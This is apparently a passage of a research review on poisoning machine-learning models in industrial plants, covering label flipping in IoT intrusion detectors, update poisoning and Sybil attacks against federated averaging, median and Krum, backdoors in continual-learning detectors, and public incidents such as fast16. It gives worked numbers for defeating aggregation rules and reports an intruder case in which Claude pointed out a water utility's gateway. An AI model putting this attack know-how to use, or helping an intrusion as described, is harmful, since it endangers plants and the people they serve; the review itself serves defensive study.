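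There is also some doubt about what the other ten detectors learned as normal. The researchers describe their pool of 449,919 readings as a mix of SWaT's normal and attack recordings, but *TGLDA*, a paper on training data for plant detectors, gives the same number for the four-day attack recording alone. If the pool came only from that recording, its "normal" readings were taken between attacks, when the process may still have been recovering.

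Other limits make the results too optimistic for a plant. The validation data, which set the threshold, was clean and correctly labelled, but an engineer who missed an attack in the training data could easily miss one there too. The researchers also didn't optimise the poison against any detector. The results are too pessimistic in one respect, because the researchers had a ready-made supply of labelled attacks, which few outsiders would have. The ranking is uncertain because the researchers used only one dataset and tuned some detectors much more thoroughly than others.

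An earlier experiment gives a reason not to rely on the one-class SVM or the isolation forest, because it suggests their stability on SWaT may not carry over to other data or larger amounts of poison. *Robust IoT security using isolation forest and one class SVM algorithms* (Zahoor, Abbasi and colleagues, 2025) relabelled 30% of the attack records in an IoT dataset as normal and retrained both detectors. Both got significantly worse. The relabelled records equalled about 17% of the normal training records, a larger share than in the SWaT test. The isolation forest was already poor before the poisoning, with an F1 of 0.13. The paper also lists the attack label itself among the most informative inputs, which casts doubt on the clean scores.

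### Flipped labels in IoT networks

Many intrusion detectors for IoT networks are classifiers trained on labelled examples of normal traffic and attacks. An attacker who can change the labels can poison the classifier by marking attacks as normal, or normal traffic as an attack, without changing any measurements. Researchers call this label flipping.

*Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) tested four classifiers on three public datasets. CICIoT2023 contains traffic from 105 devices and 33 types of attack, Edge-IIoTset covers 14 attacks on industrial IoT systems, and N-BaIoT comes from devices infected with the Mirai and Bashlite botnets. The researchers flipped labels, added extreme values, inserted made-up abnormal records, and altered malicious records to look like normal traffic.

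Label flipping did the most harm, reducing accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression (a simple linear method) and a deep neural network lost the most accuracy. Random forest and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, lost less. Disguising malicious records badly affected logistic regression and the neural network on CICIoT2023 but had little effect on the other datasets.

The paper doesn't give the share of records that the researchers poisoned, so it is unclear whether the 40% loss took a few flipped labels or most of them. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives rates and reports a similar ranking of models, though its tests used pictures of digits and clothes. With 5% to 20% of labels flipped, a random forest lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, while linear methods lost noticeably more.

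Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested classifiers that update with every new record. They used one IoT traffic dataset, IoTID20, and reported results with 0%, 40% and 100% of the training records poisoned. With 40% of labels flipped, F1 fell from 0.911 to 0.259 for leveraging bagging and from 0.911 to 0.391 for streaming random patches. Both combine many decision trees, so not all such methods show the steadiness that Wulnye and colleagues found. F1 for a third such method, adaptive random forest, fell only from 0.914 to 0.860.

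Two single-tree classifiers stayed at exactly 0.914, but this stability is not evidence that they resist poisoning. About 94% of the test records belong to one class, and a program that always named the most common class in its training data would also score 0.914. Flipping 40% of the labels leaves the same class in the majority, so the program would still give the same answer. When the researchers flipped every label, both trees fell to 0.006, as that program would.

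Nwokoye and colleagues also added random noise of up to 10% of each input's range. The effects were erratic, and the adaptive random forest even improved to 0.980 at a 40% rate. They haven't yet compared repeated runs, so chance may explain some of these differences. They also ran concept drift detectors, but none of the alarms in the label-flipping tests coincided with a flipped record.

An outsider with one captured device would struggle to reach the 40% rate that Nwokoye and colleagues call mild. *FortiNIDS*, another study of IoT intrusion detectors, poisoned half of its training samples and acknowledges that its rates may exceed those in practice.

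An attacker may need far fewer records if the model reuses them at every update, as the intrusion detector in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* does. Flipping the labels in its store of old examples reduced accuracy from 0.9995 to 0.0053, even with the smallest store. A backdoor in the same store was much harder to notice because overall accuracy stayed above 0.97, even though the detector misclassified 95% to 100% of traffic that carried a hidden timing pattern.

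### From network traffic to plant processes

These results apply most directly to the intrusion detectors on a plant's network and are weaker evidence about detectors that monitor the physical process. Network records describe features such as packet sizes, timing and connections, while process records describe levels, flows and pump states that physically depend on each other. Alsaidlani and colleagues note that false data for an anomaly detector has to remain consistent over time, and that researchers can judge an attack on a control loop only while the loop is running. Flipping labels does not test the data's consistency over time or the attack's effect on a running loop.

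A process detector that trains only on normal data also has no attack labels to flip. The closest equivalent is injecting attack records into that data, so the SWaT experiment is the better guide despite its flaws.

The same attack can appear in one kind of data and not the other. SWaT's public network recordings cover the traffic between the controllers and the computers above them, but not the connections from the sensors to the controllers. If an attacker warmed a temperature probe, the format and timing of the recorded messages would stay the same, and the attack would show up only in the process data.

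## What can one compromised device do when many devices train a model together?

In federated learning, each device trains a shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server. If the server simply averages these changes, one compromised device can corrupt the model that every participant receives. Other ways of combining the changes stop a lone attacker fairly well, but they can fail when the attacker controls many devices or creates fake ones.

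### One round of training

Suppose 20 waterworks train a shared anomaly detector for their tanks, each through one gateway. The server sends every gateway the current model. Each gateway trains its copy on its own plant's readings, subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and sends back the difference, called an update. The server combines the 20 updates, adds the result to the old model and sends out the new version for the next round. Experiments often run for 100 or 200 rounds.

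The usual way to combine the updates is federated averaging, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, describe as a weighted sum. With G for the shared model's parameters, u(i) for the update from device i and n(i) for the number of records on that device, the rule is:

new G = old G + sum over devices i of w(i) × u(i)

where w(i) = n(i) / (total number of records on all participating devices)

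A device with twice as many records therefore counts twice as much.

Industrial firms are interested in this method because they often can't pool their data. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization* (2026) gives industrial regulations, business secrets and cyber security as the reasons. *FedTR* (2026), which concerns visual inspection, adds privacy laws in Singapore and Europe, and notes that each plant has limited data. Training together can make up for that shortage. In *Federated Learning for Distributed CNC Tool Wear Prediction* (2026), Khan, Stallmann and colleagues divided real records of worn cutting tools among simulated participants. The shared model predicted wear almost as well as a model trained on all the records in one place, and much better than models trained on only one participant's records.

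The same privacy protects an attacker. The server receives only a list of parameter changes and can't determine whether they came from a real tank, falsified readings or no readings. It also has to accept each device's own count of its records. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update, so the server can't compare one gateway's update with another's. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial software platforms they examined don't use secure aggregation.

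*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) explains that update poisoning is potentially stronger than data poisoning, because an attacker can send updates that no training data could produce. But the attacker has to break into the gateway to send them, and can falsify readings without doing so.

### One attacker among twenty

In a hypothetical plant, 20 gateways with the same number of records train a shared detector. For one of the detector's parameters, 19 honest gateways each send an update of +0.10. The attacker controls the other gateway and wants the average to be −0.10, so that the parameter moves the wrong way. The honest updates add up to 1.9 and the total has to be −2.0, so the attacker must send −3.9.

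That number is 39 times as large as an honest update, and a server that checked individual updates would detect it. But if the server also accepts the record counts that gateways report, the attacker can claim to have ten times as many records as anyone else, and an update of −0.48 is then enough. Capping the number of records a device can claim prevents this. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found such a cap highly effective against data poisoning in large networks of devices.

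Researchers have proposed many replacements for the plain average, known as robust aggregation rules. Four of them cover the main ideas.

**Clipping** limits the size of each update. If the limit is 0.2, the server shrinks −3.9 to −0.2 before averaging, and the result is 0.085. The attacker can still influence the average, but no more than an honest gateway with an unusually large update. In a real model with many parameters, the server measures the length of the whole update and, if it exceeds the limit, scales all its values down by the same factor.

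**The median** is the middle value when the server sorts the updates for one parameter. Here it stays at 0.10, however extreme the attacker's number is.

**The trimmed mean** removes the m highest and m lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest, where m is the number of attackers the server's operator expects. With m = 1, the server discards −3.9 and one honest value, and the result is 0.10. If there are two attackers but the operator expected only one, the second −3.9 stays in and the result is −0.12.

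**Krum** compares whole updates. It adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. A variant, Multi-Krum, repeats the selection and averages the chosen updates. With 20 participants and one expected attacker, it can average up to 15 updates. Both methods compare every pair of updates, which takes a lot of computation with thousands of phones but little with 20 gateways.

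All four rules count participants, so an attacker can try to defeat them by inventing false ones, which researchers call Sybils. Suppose the attacker's gateway poses as 20 devices that each send −0.10. The server then receives 39 updates, 20 of them false. None of the false updates is larger than an honest one, but the median becomes −0.10. Krum also selects a false update, because each false update is identical to 19 others, while each honest one is identical to only 18.

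| Rule | One attacker sends −3.9 | One attacker poses as 20 devices that send −0.10 | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.10 | −0.003 | Every participant is honest |
| Clipping at 0.2 | 0.085 | −0.003 | Attackers are few, and harmful updates are large |
| Median | 0.10 | −0.10 | Fewer than half the participants are malicious |
| Trimmed mean, m = 1 | 0.10 | −0.003 | No more than m participants are malicious |
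| Krum | 0.10 | −0.10 | Honest updates resemble each other and outnumber false ones |

The average and the trimmed mean look better than the median against the false identities, but only because the attacker sent small values. Larger values would do more damage against the plain average.

An attacker can create Sybils only if the server accepts participants without checking who they are. An operator can prevent this by issuing each plant's gateway its own credentials, although the attacker could still steal credentials. A gateway that forwards updates for many other devices is also a danger, because an intruder there might be able to alter all the updates unless each device signed its own.

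### What the attack experiments found

*SCA* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested false identities, called Sybils, in a simulated industrial network of 50 devices. The researchers had no industrial data, so they used two standard picture collections, Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). The malicious devices flipped labels, for example by marking dogs as cats, and each created five to nine Sybils. The attackers also averaged their poisoned models and all sent the same result so that none would stand out.

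The server picked five participants at random in each round. With two malicious devices and no Sybils, 3% of the updates it averaged were malicious. When each of the two added five Sybils, the share rose to 22%. That is close to the 20% expected by chance, since 12 of the 60 identities were then false or malicious. Other figures in the paper fit less well. For example, five malicious devices with five Sybils each make up 40% of the identities (30 of 75), but the paper reports that only 27% of the averaged updates were malicious.

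With those five devices, the model made the mistakes the attacker wanted on CIFAR-10 more than twice as often as a clean model, while its accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. Xiao and colleagues counted unusual updates and found fewer than in an attack without Sybils, but they didn't test the attack against any robust rule. Sending identical copies might make the attack easier to detect, because a defence called FoolsGold looks for participants whose updates are suspiciously similar. However, *XFED* (2026) found FoolsGold very unreliable when there are few attackers.

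*Undermining Federated Learning Accuracy in EdgeIoT via Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to make false updates look ordinary. The attacker needs no training data. It listens to the updates that neighbouring devices send by radio and trains a neural network on the relations between them. The network then produces an update meant to do as much harm as possible while staying within a set distance of the honest ones.

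Two of the seven simulated devices were malicious. Over 100 rounds, accuracy fluctuated between 50% and 70% on CIFAR-10 and between 50% and 80% on Fashion-MNIST. The paper doesn't state the accuracy without an attack, so it is hard to tell how much of this the attack caused. In a separate test with three malicious devices out of eight, the false updates were closer to the shared model than the honest ones were. A server that rejects updates far from the shared model would therefore have trouble finding the false ones, but Li and colleagues measured only the distances and didn't test such a defence. Encrypting the radio link would prevent the attacker from reading the updates it has to copy.

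*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested the third attack on photographs of steel surface defects, power line faults, and textures of materials such as wood and stone. The attacker wants the shared model to mistake one class for another, such as one kind of defect for a different kind. The malicious devices train an image generator together with a second network, the discriminator, which checks whether a picture matches its label. They give the discriminator real pictures of the first defect labeled as the second and mark these pairs as genuine. The generator learns to produce new pictures of the first defect with the second defect's label, and the malicious devices then train on these pictures.

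Eight of the 20 devices were malicious, and the server picked ten devices in each round. With plain averaging, the model made the mistake the attacker wanted on 84% of the relevant test pictures, averaged over the three collections. Overall accuracy fell by about nine percentage points, to 85%. The attack's success rate was between 15.57 and 30.8 percentage points higher than those of earlier attacks. The abstract incorrectly gives the improvement as 83.97%, which is the attack's own success rate.

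The attack also worked against three defences, though the researchers tested each on only one collection:

| Defence | Pictures | Desired mistake | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with no attack or defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, which groups updates, removes outliers and adds noise | Power lines | 56.5% | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| RLR, which adjusts the learning rate when updates look abnormal | Steel | 70% | 77.3% | 94.4% |
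| Krum | Textures | 75% | 87.8% | 99.2% |

These results are a reason not to rely on Krum alone, but they aren't enough to rank the defences. The 56.5% is probably 13 of 23 pictures, since one class in the power-line test set has 23. On steel, accuracy was 17 points lower than normal, which an engineer with a clean test set should notice. The attacker also controlled 40% of the devices. The attack's success rose with the share of malicious devices, so one captured camera out of 20 would presumably achieve much less.

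An experiment on data from an industrial IoT testbed suggests that the effects of such attacks can be erratic. In *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs*, Ferrag, Kantarci and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to recognise normal traffic and 14 kinds of network attack. The malicious participants labelled normal traffic as an attack. With three of ten participants malicious and the data spread evenly, final accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 94.9% with no malicious participants. During training, however, accuracy dropped to 17% in the fifth round and 21% in the ninth.

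The paper's most alarming figure is a fall in accuracy from 94.18% to 30.04%, with seven malicious participants and unevenly spread data. Accuracy was still 93.99% after the ninth round and fell to 30.04% in the tenth and last. If Ferrag and colleagues had stopped after the ninth round, they would have reported almost no damage. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how stable an attack is over time instead of looking only at the last round. These swings also matter to a plant because a gateway may install the new model after any round.

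### How many participants can an attacker control?

In all these experiments, malicious participants made up a large share of the total or used Sybils to increase their number. Earlier studies commonly assumed that 20% to 50% of participants were malicious, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider unrealistic. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25%. The researchers put the realistic limit at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for update poisoning. Two of the four worked at Google, which uses federated learning in the keyboard, but the team explains its estimates in detail.

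With those shares, attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy did little harm. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with data poisoning and to 82.9% with update poisoning, even though the server used a plain average. Robust rules kept the drop below one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were malicious.

Much of this protection comes from chance. A server with thousands of participants picks a few of them for each round, and most rounds include no attacker. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the server picks ten of 100 participants for each round. An attacker must control 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure that a round includes at least four malicious participants. The chance that a particular device is picked five times in a row is 0.001%.

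A federation of 20 plants has no such protection if every plant takes part in every round. One captured gateway is then 5% of the participants, 500 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for update poisoning on phones. They acknowledge that a single attacker in a round can ruin a plain average. *XFED*, a study of attackers who don't coordinate, shows that a larger share of attackers does more damage even under a robust rule. In its simulation with 10,000 participants and shopping data, the attack's measured impact under a rule called SignGuard rose from 22 with 5% malicious participants to 73 with 20%, which left the model nearly unusable.

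Shejwalkar and colleagues make a different argument about small federations, such as those formed by banks or hospitals. These organisations sign contracts with each other and employ professionals to maintain their software. An attacker would have to break into one and stay there for many rounds. The researchers consider this so unlikely that they tested only data poisoning, which had no effect even when all the false data came from a few organisations. They also assume that operators have already dealt with Sybils.

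This argument is only partly convincing for plants. The participants are registered, so Sybils should be rare. But known flaws in plant devices often go unfixed for a long time, and past incidents suggest that a determined intruder can stay in a network for months, long enough for many rounds of training.

The bigger problem is that many plants may use the same gateway. Suppose each of the 20 plants has a 2% chance of a break-in, independent of the others. The chance that an attacker controls at least 11 of them, and therefore the median, is less than one in a trillion. Now suppose 12 of the plants use the same model of gateway and someone finds a flaw in it. If the chance that an attacker exploits the flaw at all 12 is 1%, the chance that the attacker controls the median is also 1%. To judge whether a robust rule will withstand an attack, an operator should therefore count how many participants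 share a product, a software version or a service firm.

One good objection is that a shared flaw doesn't give the attacker access to every gateway, since some will be behind firewalls or already patched. Another is that an attacker with 12 gateways may have easier ways to do harm. Shejwalkar and colleagues similarly argue that anyone able to capture a tenth or more of the phones training a model could probably also take over the training server. In a plant, that person might be an intruder at the supplier that manages both the gateways and the server, and no aggregation rule helps once the attacker controls the server.

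The reassuring results from Shejwalkar and colleagues also apply only to attacks on general accuracy. An attacker who wants the detector to miss one particular overflow has an easier task. They cite an earlier experiment in which a single attacker made a model trained with plain averaging misclassify one chosen example every time. A single attacker who poisons updates is therefore a realistic threat to a small federation of plants if the server takes a plain average. An attack that compromises 40% of the devices is realistic mainly where the devices share a weakness.

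### When an honest plant looks malicious

Robust rules treat unusual updates as suspicious, but uncompromised plants can also send unusual updates because their data differ. *Modular Federated Learning* (Vicente et al., 2025) describes work on federated learning in which even reading the labels on packing boxes produces different data from one factory to the next. Tanks differ at least as much, in size, pumps and the demand for water.

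Suppose 17 of the 20 waterworks send +0.10 for some parameter. The other three are in a ski resort, where demand peaks in winter, and they send −0.30. A plain average gives 0.04, which partly reflects the resort's values. The median is 0.10, and so is a trimmed mean that removes three values from each end. With either of the last two methods, the shared detector learns nothing about ski resorts and may raise false alarms there every winter. If an attacker controlled the three plants, the server could receive exactly the same 20 numbers, so it could not distinguish the two cases from the updates alone.

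The loss of accuracy can be large. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10, with the pictures spread unevenly over 1,000 participants. Krum reached only 46.9% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for the plain average, partly because it keeps only one update. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the median 84.2%, and clipping and the trimmed mean 86.6%. The milder rules therefore reduced accuracy little on average, but an average over all the test pictures may not show a heavy loss for a few unusual participants.

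Differences among honest updates also make an attacker harder to detect. If honest updates range from −0.05 to +0.25, a captured gateway can send −0.05 in every round without standing out. The server's operator could loosen the rule to accommodate the ski resorts, but that would let larger false updates through.

One option is to train separate models for groups of similar plants. Updates within a group should be more alike, so a false one is easier to spot. But the groups are smaller, so one attacker among the three ski resorts is a third of the participants. Each plant can also adjust the shared model to its own data after training. This helps an unusual plant, but Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that it can't repair a shared model that is already badly corrupted.

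### From simulations to running plants

It is unclear how many plants use federated learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues name Google's keyboard, Apple's voice assistant Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank as users, none of which is industrial. Khan and colleagues simulated their participants. They treat it as an open question whether better predictions justify the more complex system, though they conclude that the improvement does. Companies may also run such systems without publishing anything about them.

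Chen and colleagues list 14 software platforms for this kind of training, built by companies and universities, some of them only for simulations. Eleven offer no specific protection against poisoning. The other three, from IBM, Alibaba and the makers of a platform called Flower, include Krum or a related rule. If a group of waterworks chose one of the eleven and kept plain averaging, it would have no defence against a gateway that sends −3.9 unless its engineers added a limit themselves.

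## Why would an attacker poison a model, and has it happened?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider poisoning a model in an industrial plant. One likely reason is that someone who controls a sensor or controller can usually do harm directly, without waiting for a model to learn from bad data. Poisoning makes more sense when a quick attack would fail, or when the attacker can reach the plant's data but not its machines.

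### The direct way to do harm

An attacker switched valves in an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system to manual and fixed them open. Liquid carbon dioxide ran into the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review from the Russian security company, describes the case. Profero, which handled the response, attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, a group it links to the Iranian state.

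Cruder attacks can also stop equipment. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that intruders found American water companies' controllers on the internet, changed their network addresses and set passwords. Several companies could no longer see their connected equipment, and some of it shut down.

False readings can also cause damage without a learning model. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in 2025 because of interference with its satellite positioning, according to the *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026). *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes how fake sensor readings can make an industrial system adjust itself in ways that damage the equipment or the product. In the tank example, a controller that receives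 a false low level keeps filling the tank, whatever the detector has learned.

Ginter and colleagues expect even state-backed teams to use the cheapest and simplest tools that will do the job. They conclude that states have stronger tools in reserve. But the same reasoning makes poisoning less likely, because an attacker who can already open a valve has little reason to spend months teaching a detector to ignore the valve opening.

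### When the detour could pay

An attacker may poison a model that serves as a detector so that a later attack raises no alert, as in the scenario that Kravchik and colleagues tested. This helps more when the later attack takes longer. A ten-minute attack may be over before anyone responds to an alert, but an attack that adds slightly too little disinfectant for three weeks would fail if the detector caught it on the first day.

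Even then, the attacker may have a quicker way to silence the alarm. In another of the refrigeration cases, the intruder changed the controllers' alarm limits and protection thresholds directly. Employees noticed the changes, which did no damage. An engineer can compare an alarm limit with a written record, but can't read a change spread over thousands of model parameters. Slow poisoning therefore has an advantage in a plant that checks its settings and acts on its alerts, but is unnecessary in a plant that does neither.

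An attacker might also poison a model because the corruption may remain after the plant has cleaned or replaced the compromised device. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, included this idea in a set of attack scenarios for machine learning in advanced reactors. In that scenario, the attacker keeps access by putting a backdoor in the environment where engineers train the models.

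After the plant replaces the captured sensor, the poisoned tank detector may still accept the planned attack, but the attacker has to break in again to carry it out. Without a second break-in, a poisoned model can do harm only if someone acts on its output, such as advice to postpone a repair. The corruption may also fade. If the plant always trains on the latest 12 weeks of readings, the false ones will be gone from the training data 12 weeks after the sensor is replaced. And if the detector has learned to accept only the false level, it will raise an alert as soon as the true readings return.

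Gradual harm may also look like normal wear or concept drift. Suppose bad advice from a model makes a pump run slightly too hard and last three years instead of five. Few engineers would suspect an attack. Engineers who notice the model becoming less accurate will probably blame concept drift and retrain it, perhaps on more false data. But an attacker who has taken over the pump's controller could cause the same damage without involving a model.

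Poisoning makes the most sense for an attacker who can't reach the controller, such as an intruder in the office network of a plant with a one-way link. If engineers train their models on an office copy of the historian, altering that copy may be the intruder's only way to affect the process.

### What a poisoner has to know

Poisoning a model through live readings takes time, and the attacker risks discovery throughout. The slowest successful attack in the SWaT experiments would take 39 weeks if the model were retrained weekly. Assuming a 5% chance of discovery each week, the attacker has a 14% chance of going undetected for that long. If the weekly risk is 1%, that rises to 68%.

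Some intruders stay that long. According to Kaspersky's review, a group called OceanLotus entered the network of a Vietnamese construction corporation in or before November 2024 and remained until February 2026. Ginter and colleagues report that attackers spent months inside the networks before damaging equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites on 29 December 2025. Neither Kaspersky nor Ginter and colleagues say that the intruders controlled a sensor whose readings trained a model, although the intruders had enough time to poison one.

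Fewer attackers understand the industrial process they are targeting. Kaspersky describes many recent attempts to interfere with industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Its clearest example is ZionSiphon, malware meant to raise chlorine levels, flow and pressure at Israeli desalination and water treatment plants. But a mistake in the code that checks whether the malware is in Israel makes it delete itself, and much of the code for communicating with controllers is unfinished.

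Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* compares this with the refrigeration attack. Sending a command to a controller is easy, but the intruder at the food plant also had to know which valve positions would flood a compressor and that flooding would destroy it. Most of the roughly forty cases in Kaspersky's review did not get that far. They involved ordinary phishing, hidden remote access or ransomware.

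A poisoner needs all this knowledge and more. The false readings have to look normal, and if the process reacts to them, they can cause a shutdown before the model has learned anything. It also helps to know when the plant retrains the model. Intruders often copy controller settings and alarm files, but the retraining schedule is more likely to be on the computer that trains the model. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule can keep sending slightly false readings and wait, but it's hard to decide when to send a larger change, because one sent before the model has adapted will raise an alert.

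AI may give attackers some of the process knowledge they lack. In the Mexican case that Dragos reported, the intruder was only looking for data to steal until Claude pointed out the water utility's industrial gateway. The attempt to guess its passwords failed. Help Net Security calls the attack worthless but considers it important that Claude identified the target, because ZionSiphon's developers lacked this kind of understanding. Recognising a gateway is still much easier than designing weeks of believable readings for the process behind it.

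### From a wrong output to real harm

A detector that has learned to accept an attack does no damage until someone carries the attack out. In the tank example, the attack would cause an overflow. A float switch wired directly to the inlet valve would prevent this, because it works without the controller, the network or the model. A slow change in water quality is harder to stop this way, and the plant would depend on laboratory samples to detect it.

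Poisoning can instead make a detector raise too many alerts. If 99 out of 100 alerts are false, an operator who ignores them all is right 99% of the time but misses every attack. An attacker who still controls a sensor can cause false alerts immediately by sending strange values, so poisoning is useful only if the attacker wants the alerts to continue after losing the sensor. Someone who investigates the alerts will also probably find the model at fault and retrain it.

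An attacker who poisons a predictive maintenance model might want the plant to skip a repair. Suppose a type of pump tends to fail soon after its vibration reaches 7 mm per second, and someone with access to the historian changes the records so that past failures seem to have happened at 9 mm per second. The retrained model then doesn't flag the pump for repair at 7 mm per second, and the pump breaks. A separate vibration switch could stop the pump first, or a mechanic on a daily round might hear the problem. The plant would still lose some production, but the pump would be less likely to injure anyone. An attacker could also lower the recorded values so that the plant replaces healthy parts, which wastes money and is even less likely to look like an attack.

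A poisoned inspection model could approve parts with one kind of defect. A leaking valve would still fail a pressure test at the end of the line, but a weak weld might pass every later test and break in use. Random checks by people are unlikely to catch the problem if few parts are faulty. If inspectors randomly check one part in 100 and the model wrongly approves ten faulty parts, the inspectors have about a 10% chance of checking at least one of them.

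A poisoned model is most directly dangerous when it chooses setpoints, especially if it can write them to the control system without an operator's approval. It might recommend too little chlorine or too high a reactor temperature. Fixed limits in the controller should reject extreme values, and an interlock should stop the process if the temperature becomes dangerous. But values inside the limits can still waste energy, wear out equipment or spoil a product, and safety systems aren't designed to prevent that.

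These safeguards work only if the attacker can't change them too. In the refrigeration case with the altered alarm limits, the intruder could also have changed the protection thresholds. Human operators are a more independent check if they can still run the plant without its computers. When ransomware hit the supervisory system of a water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, in March 2026, operators worked manually for about 16 hours and the water stayed safe. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) adds that an old server supplied gauge readings in the meantime. Manual operation would have been much harder if someone had falsified the readings at the gauges.

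### Who causes physical damage?

Ginter and colleagues counted 57 publicly known cyberattacks with physical effects in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Two of the three work for the incident database ICS STRIVE, and the third works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells one-way gateways, a type of equipment the report recommends. But they publish the full list of cases, and Dale Peterson, an OT security specialist, considers theirs the best of the vendors' reports for that reason. In *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, Peterson (2026) describes the total as very small and largely unchanged since 2022.

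The count includes more than attacks on plant equipment. It also covers attacks on ships, airports and military systems, and cases where ransomware affected only office computers but production stopped anyway. Only seven of the 57 cases were in oil and gas, water, electricity, or metals and mining. But the count is too low, because it leaves out private reports and cases the researchers could not confirm.

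Most of the attackers were ransomware criminals, who have little use for poisoning because they want the victim to notice the damage quickly and pay. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research company Forrester, says in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that organised criminals typically have little interest in causing physical harm because it is bad for business.

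States and hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) caused 14 of the 57 incidents, twice as many as in 2024. Hacktivists usually claim their attacks in public, so secret damage that looks like wear doesn't suit them. That leaves mainly states, along with the occasional competitor or saboteur for hire. A state could have the patience and specialists that poisoning requires, but it will often have an easier option.

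### Searching the incident record

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. ATLAS held 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and more than 50 in 2026, according to the training company EC-Council. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, an independent copy of the ATLAS entry on poisoning, lists three cases, none involving an industrial plant.

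In 2016, Twitter users coordinated to send abusive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations there, until it produced similar ones. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. In a separate exercise, researchers showed they could buy expired web domains and replace pictures or text in ten large training sets.

The remaining case most closely resembles an attack on a plant's detector. In 2020, analysts at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one ransomware family. Someone had used a program to produce many altered copies of one file and had submitted them to VirusTotal, a service where security companies share suspicious files. Some copies didn't run, but they still counted as members of the family. The analysts became suspicious because so many similar files, all with the same creation time, had arrived at once. A captured level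 sensor would not cause such a jump in volume if it kept sending its usual one reading per second and added a small error to each.

Other collections also describe poisoning mainly outside industrial plants. The Israeli security think tank INSS (2026) lists Tay, attacks on Wikipedia and the LAION picture collection, and a propaganda network called Pravda among its prominent cases of data poisoning. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) is about language models. OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) concerns industry, but the attackers used AI as a tool rather than corrupting a plant's model.

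Official warnings describe false data in plants, but not poisoned models. A joint US advisory from spring 2026 reported that attackers had manipulated data on control interfaces and caused disruption and financial loss, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). In separate break-ins, attackers changed the fuel levels displayed by tank gauges at American petrol stations. The gauges were connected to the internet without a password. US officials suspect hackers linked to Iran and said the break-ins caused no physical damage.

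These cases show that outsiders already falsify what operators see. If those values had entered a historian, a model might have learned from them without anyone intending it. The published accounts contain no information on whether the false values were stored or whether any of the sites used a model that learns.

### fast16 and the corrupted simulations

The nearest precedent for silently corrupting a technical model is fast16, malware whose main parts date from 2005. SentinelLabs disclosed it in 2026. It spread through Windows networks and altered the results of engineering simulations, including those of LS-DYNA, a program that calculates how materials behave under extreme stress.

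According to Kaspersky's summary, Symantec's analysis found that fast16 changed the calculations in three ways. One reduced the calculated pressure, but only in simulations of explosions and compression, when a material's density exceeded 30 g/cm³. Uranium and weapons-grade plutonium reach such densities when an explosion compresses them in a nuclear weapon. Engineers therefore received wrong results without an error message, while other simulations could run normally.

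In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) writes that Fast16 is almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that its target was Iran. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's physics sabotage engine* (2026) is more cautious and calls it plausible that Iran relied on LS-DYNA for such work. Kaspersky infers that someone used the malware, because its developers kept adding support for more versions of the simulation programs.

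fast16 did not poison a learned model. LS-DYNA calculates its results from physical equations that people wrote into the program, so there was no training to corrupt. The malware interfered with the calculation itself, which is closer to replacing a model file than to falsifying sensor readings. Its trigger resembles a backdoor, since the errors appeared only under chosen conditions.

The fast16 case still weakens the objection that poisoning a model is needlessly indirect. Whoever built fast16 put great effort into corrupting calculations because the calculations were the target. An attacker could likewise target a model that recommends setpoints or inspects welds. But building fast16 required a rare understanding of nuclear weapons design, so it is not evidence that ordinary intruders could do something similar.

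### Why the lack of reports proves little

About 21 years passed between the creation of fast16 and its public discovery. A poisoned model could be just as hard to find, since MITRE's *Poison Training Data* warns that the resulting flaws "may not be easily detectable". To discover the poisoning, the plant would have to notice that its model had changed, rule out drift as the cause, and still have the old training data to examine. The Takepoint survey suggests that few organisations have tested their protections for AI.

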